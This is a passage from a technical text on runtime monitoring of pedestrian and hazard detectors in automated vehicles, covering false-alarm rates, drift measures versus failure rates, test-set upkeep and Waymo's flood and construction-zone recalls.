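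The study measured false alarms on Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images with fewer and coarser categories. The models found 91% to 98% of the labelled elements in these images, but 18% to 54% of their detections were wrong. A false alarm can make a car stop in dense traffic, which is itself a hazard. The study concludes that 73% recall is too low for a vehicle to rely on such a model alone, but that the models can help people check routes in advance.

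False alarms matter more when violations of the ODD are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 images show conditions outside it, and a model recognises 73% of these but raises an alarm on 5% of the others. It raises about 57 alarms, and only about seven are correct. A vehicle can combine several images before it reacts, but this helps less if the model makes the same mistake in each one.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) estimates how far a system can rely on its detector in current conditions, using a self-parking car as an example. A hazard analysis identifies conditions that affect the detector, such as fog, light and speed, and a Bayesian network links them to the quality of the training data, the model's uncertainty and its test results. While the car drives, the network uses sensor readings of these conditions to calculate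 a confidence score. Experts typically choose the network's initial probabilities, so the score can only be as good as their judgment until data replace it.

The method can also adjust the limits of the ODD based on whether the car stayed safe in simulated drives. People need to check the new limits because the rules that define them can contradict each other. In the published example, for the same light and fog, one rule puts every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little rain.

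### Why an alarm is not a failure rate

A distance measures how much the inputs have changed, not how often the model is wrong. Take two months with these shares in the running example:

| | Fine day | Fine night | Rainy day | Rainy night | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 4.50% |
| Dry month | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 3.45% |
| Wet month | 20% | 35% | 30% | 15% | 5.55% |

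The two months are equally far from the specification by total variation distance (0.20) and by chi-squared divided by the number of items (0.18). A monitor using either measure would raise the same alarm in both months, although the detector fails less often than expected in one and more often in the other.

Failures can also increase without any change in the inputs, in which case no comparison of inputs can reveal the increase. For example, if the operator decides that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians, the camera records the same images as before, but every scooter rider the detector misses is now a failure.

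To measure the failure rate, people have to look at recordings and mark what was there, because the detector's log does not contain the pedestrians it missed. The team needs to label about 430 independent pedestrians from rainy nights to have an 80% probability of detecting a rise in the miss rate on such nights from 15% to 20%. These pedestrians must come from a random sample of the recordings, because looking only at recordings that triggered an alarm shows how often alarms are justified but not what the monitor overlooks.

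Many teams watch indirect signs. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that 47% of survey respondents used automated monitoring, 19% monitored by hand and 9% relied on user feedback. Respondents relied heavily on statistical measures and thresholds.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Field monitoring identified the event, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in the public records of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A distance measure would probably not have raised an alarm, because stopped school buses are common on American roads. The recall covers software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. Test results apply to one version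 of the software, so a team has to repeat the tests for the next version even if nothing in the street has changed.

### Updating the test set

The randomly chosen recordings that people label while the system is in use can also keep the test set up to date, since they come from the current cameras, streets and timetable. Recordings that the team chose because of an alarm or a failure belong in a separate set or in the training data.

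Once the developers use an item for retraining, neither it nor other frames of the same scene can be used for testing. The team therefore has to set aside recordings for testing before the developers see them. Otherwise the most interesting failures will all end up in the training data, and the next test will contain few cases like them.

Changing the test set and the detector together makes results hard to interpret. If the failure rate falls from 5.3% to 4.8%, the new detector may be better or the new test set may be easier. Running both detectors on both test sets separates the two effects. The team should also keep images from the old camera at least as long as any shuttle still uses it. Whenever the team changes a target share, it should record the date and the reason.

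### Waymo and the flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed for the resulting recall of 3,791 vehicles. The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio, but nobody was hurt, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (2026) describes the defect as software that may let the vehicle slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads.

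The case shows that Waymo's cars in service met a condition within their approved scope that they could not handle. It doesn't prove that the test data lacked such floods, because Waymo does not state in the filing which floods it had tested. Waymo restricted use on the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. It also began to develop a permanent remedy.

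The restriction did not prevent the next incident, on 20 May, when a sudden downpour in Atlanta trapped another empty car. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before the company's other triggers could take effect. A journalist riding in a different Waymo that day got stuck three times, as she told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The third time, the Waymo took the right lane, although other cars were passing more easily in the left, where the water was lower.

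*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported in November that several robotaxis had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Five days later, Waymo announced a pause before the next storms arrived, according to *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026).

Waymo also changed its software after its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May, in some cases because they failed to recognise the zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing software on 16 June that recognises such zones better, and began to resume freeway service on 25 June. On 30 November, however, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 of the company's driverless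 vehicles because cars had again entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped for police hand signals.

The larger the fleet, the more likely such gaps are to appear. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that Waymo provides over half a million trips a week (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). At that rate, a situation that arises on one trip in a million occurs about every two weeks.

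### Whether monitoring can make up for a weak specification

Since no team can foresee every situation, some engineers put more weight on what the system can detect in operation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance argue that safety evidence from the design stage can quickly become obsolete and that assurance must continue while the system runs. SafeML seems to support this view, because it needs trusted data but no list of attributes.

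Kuwajima and colleagues take the opposite view, that a requirements specification must come first. They call the lack of one a barrier to checking operation at all, since nobody has stated what the operational data should look like. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practice, likewise lists steps in which a team has to define a baseline for comparison and set thresholds before it can observe anything.

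SafeML takes its baseline from the training data, which may be unsuitable. If only 2% of the shuttle's training images show rainy nights, an ordinary rainy night in November will look like drift. If the training images include fog, which the ODD excludes, the monitor may not raise an alarm when the shuttle drives into it. Farhad and colleagues say methods like theirs are unlikely to solve the problem alone, and they expect a safety argument to need measures from both development and operation.

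The Waymo incidents suggest two further limits. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but had no rule that made it stop, so better recognition alone would not have helped. In Atlanta, the company had triggers for bad weather, but the water rose before they took effect. A monitor can compensate for a gap in the specification only if it recognises the situation in time and the vehicle has a safe response that works without knowing the cause. Stopping is often such a response for a slow shuttle, but it is less reliable on a freeway or in rising water.

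A broad restriction can be safer than a precise monitor while the team works on the gap. If service is suspended before a storm, the cars don't have to estimate how deep a puddle is, but passengers lose transport on days when most streets stay passable. Someone also has to decide which forecasts will suspend service, which adds a condition to the ODD.
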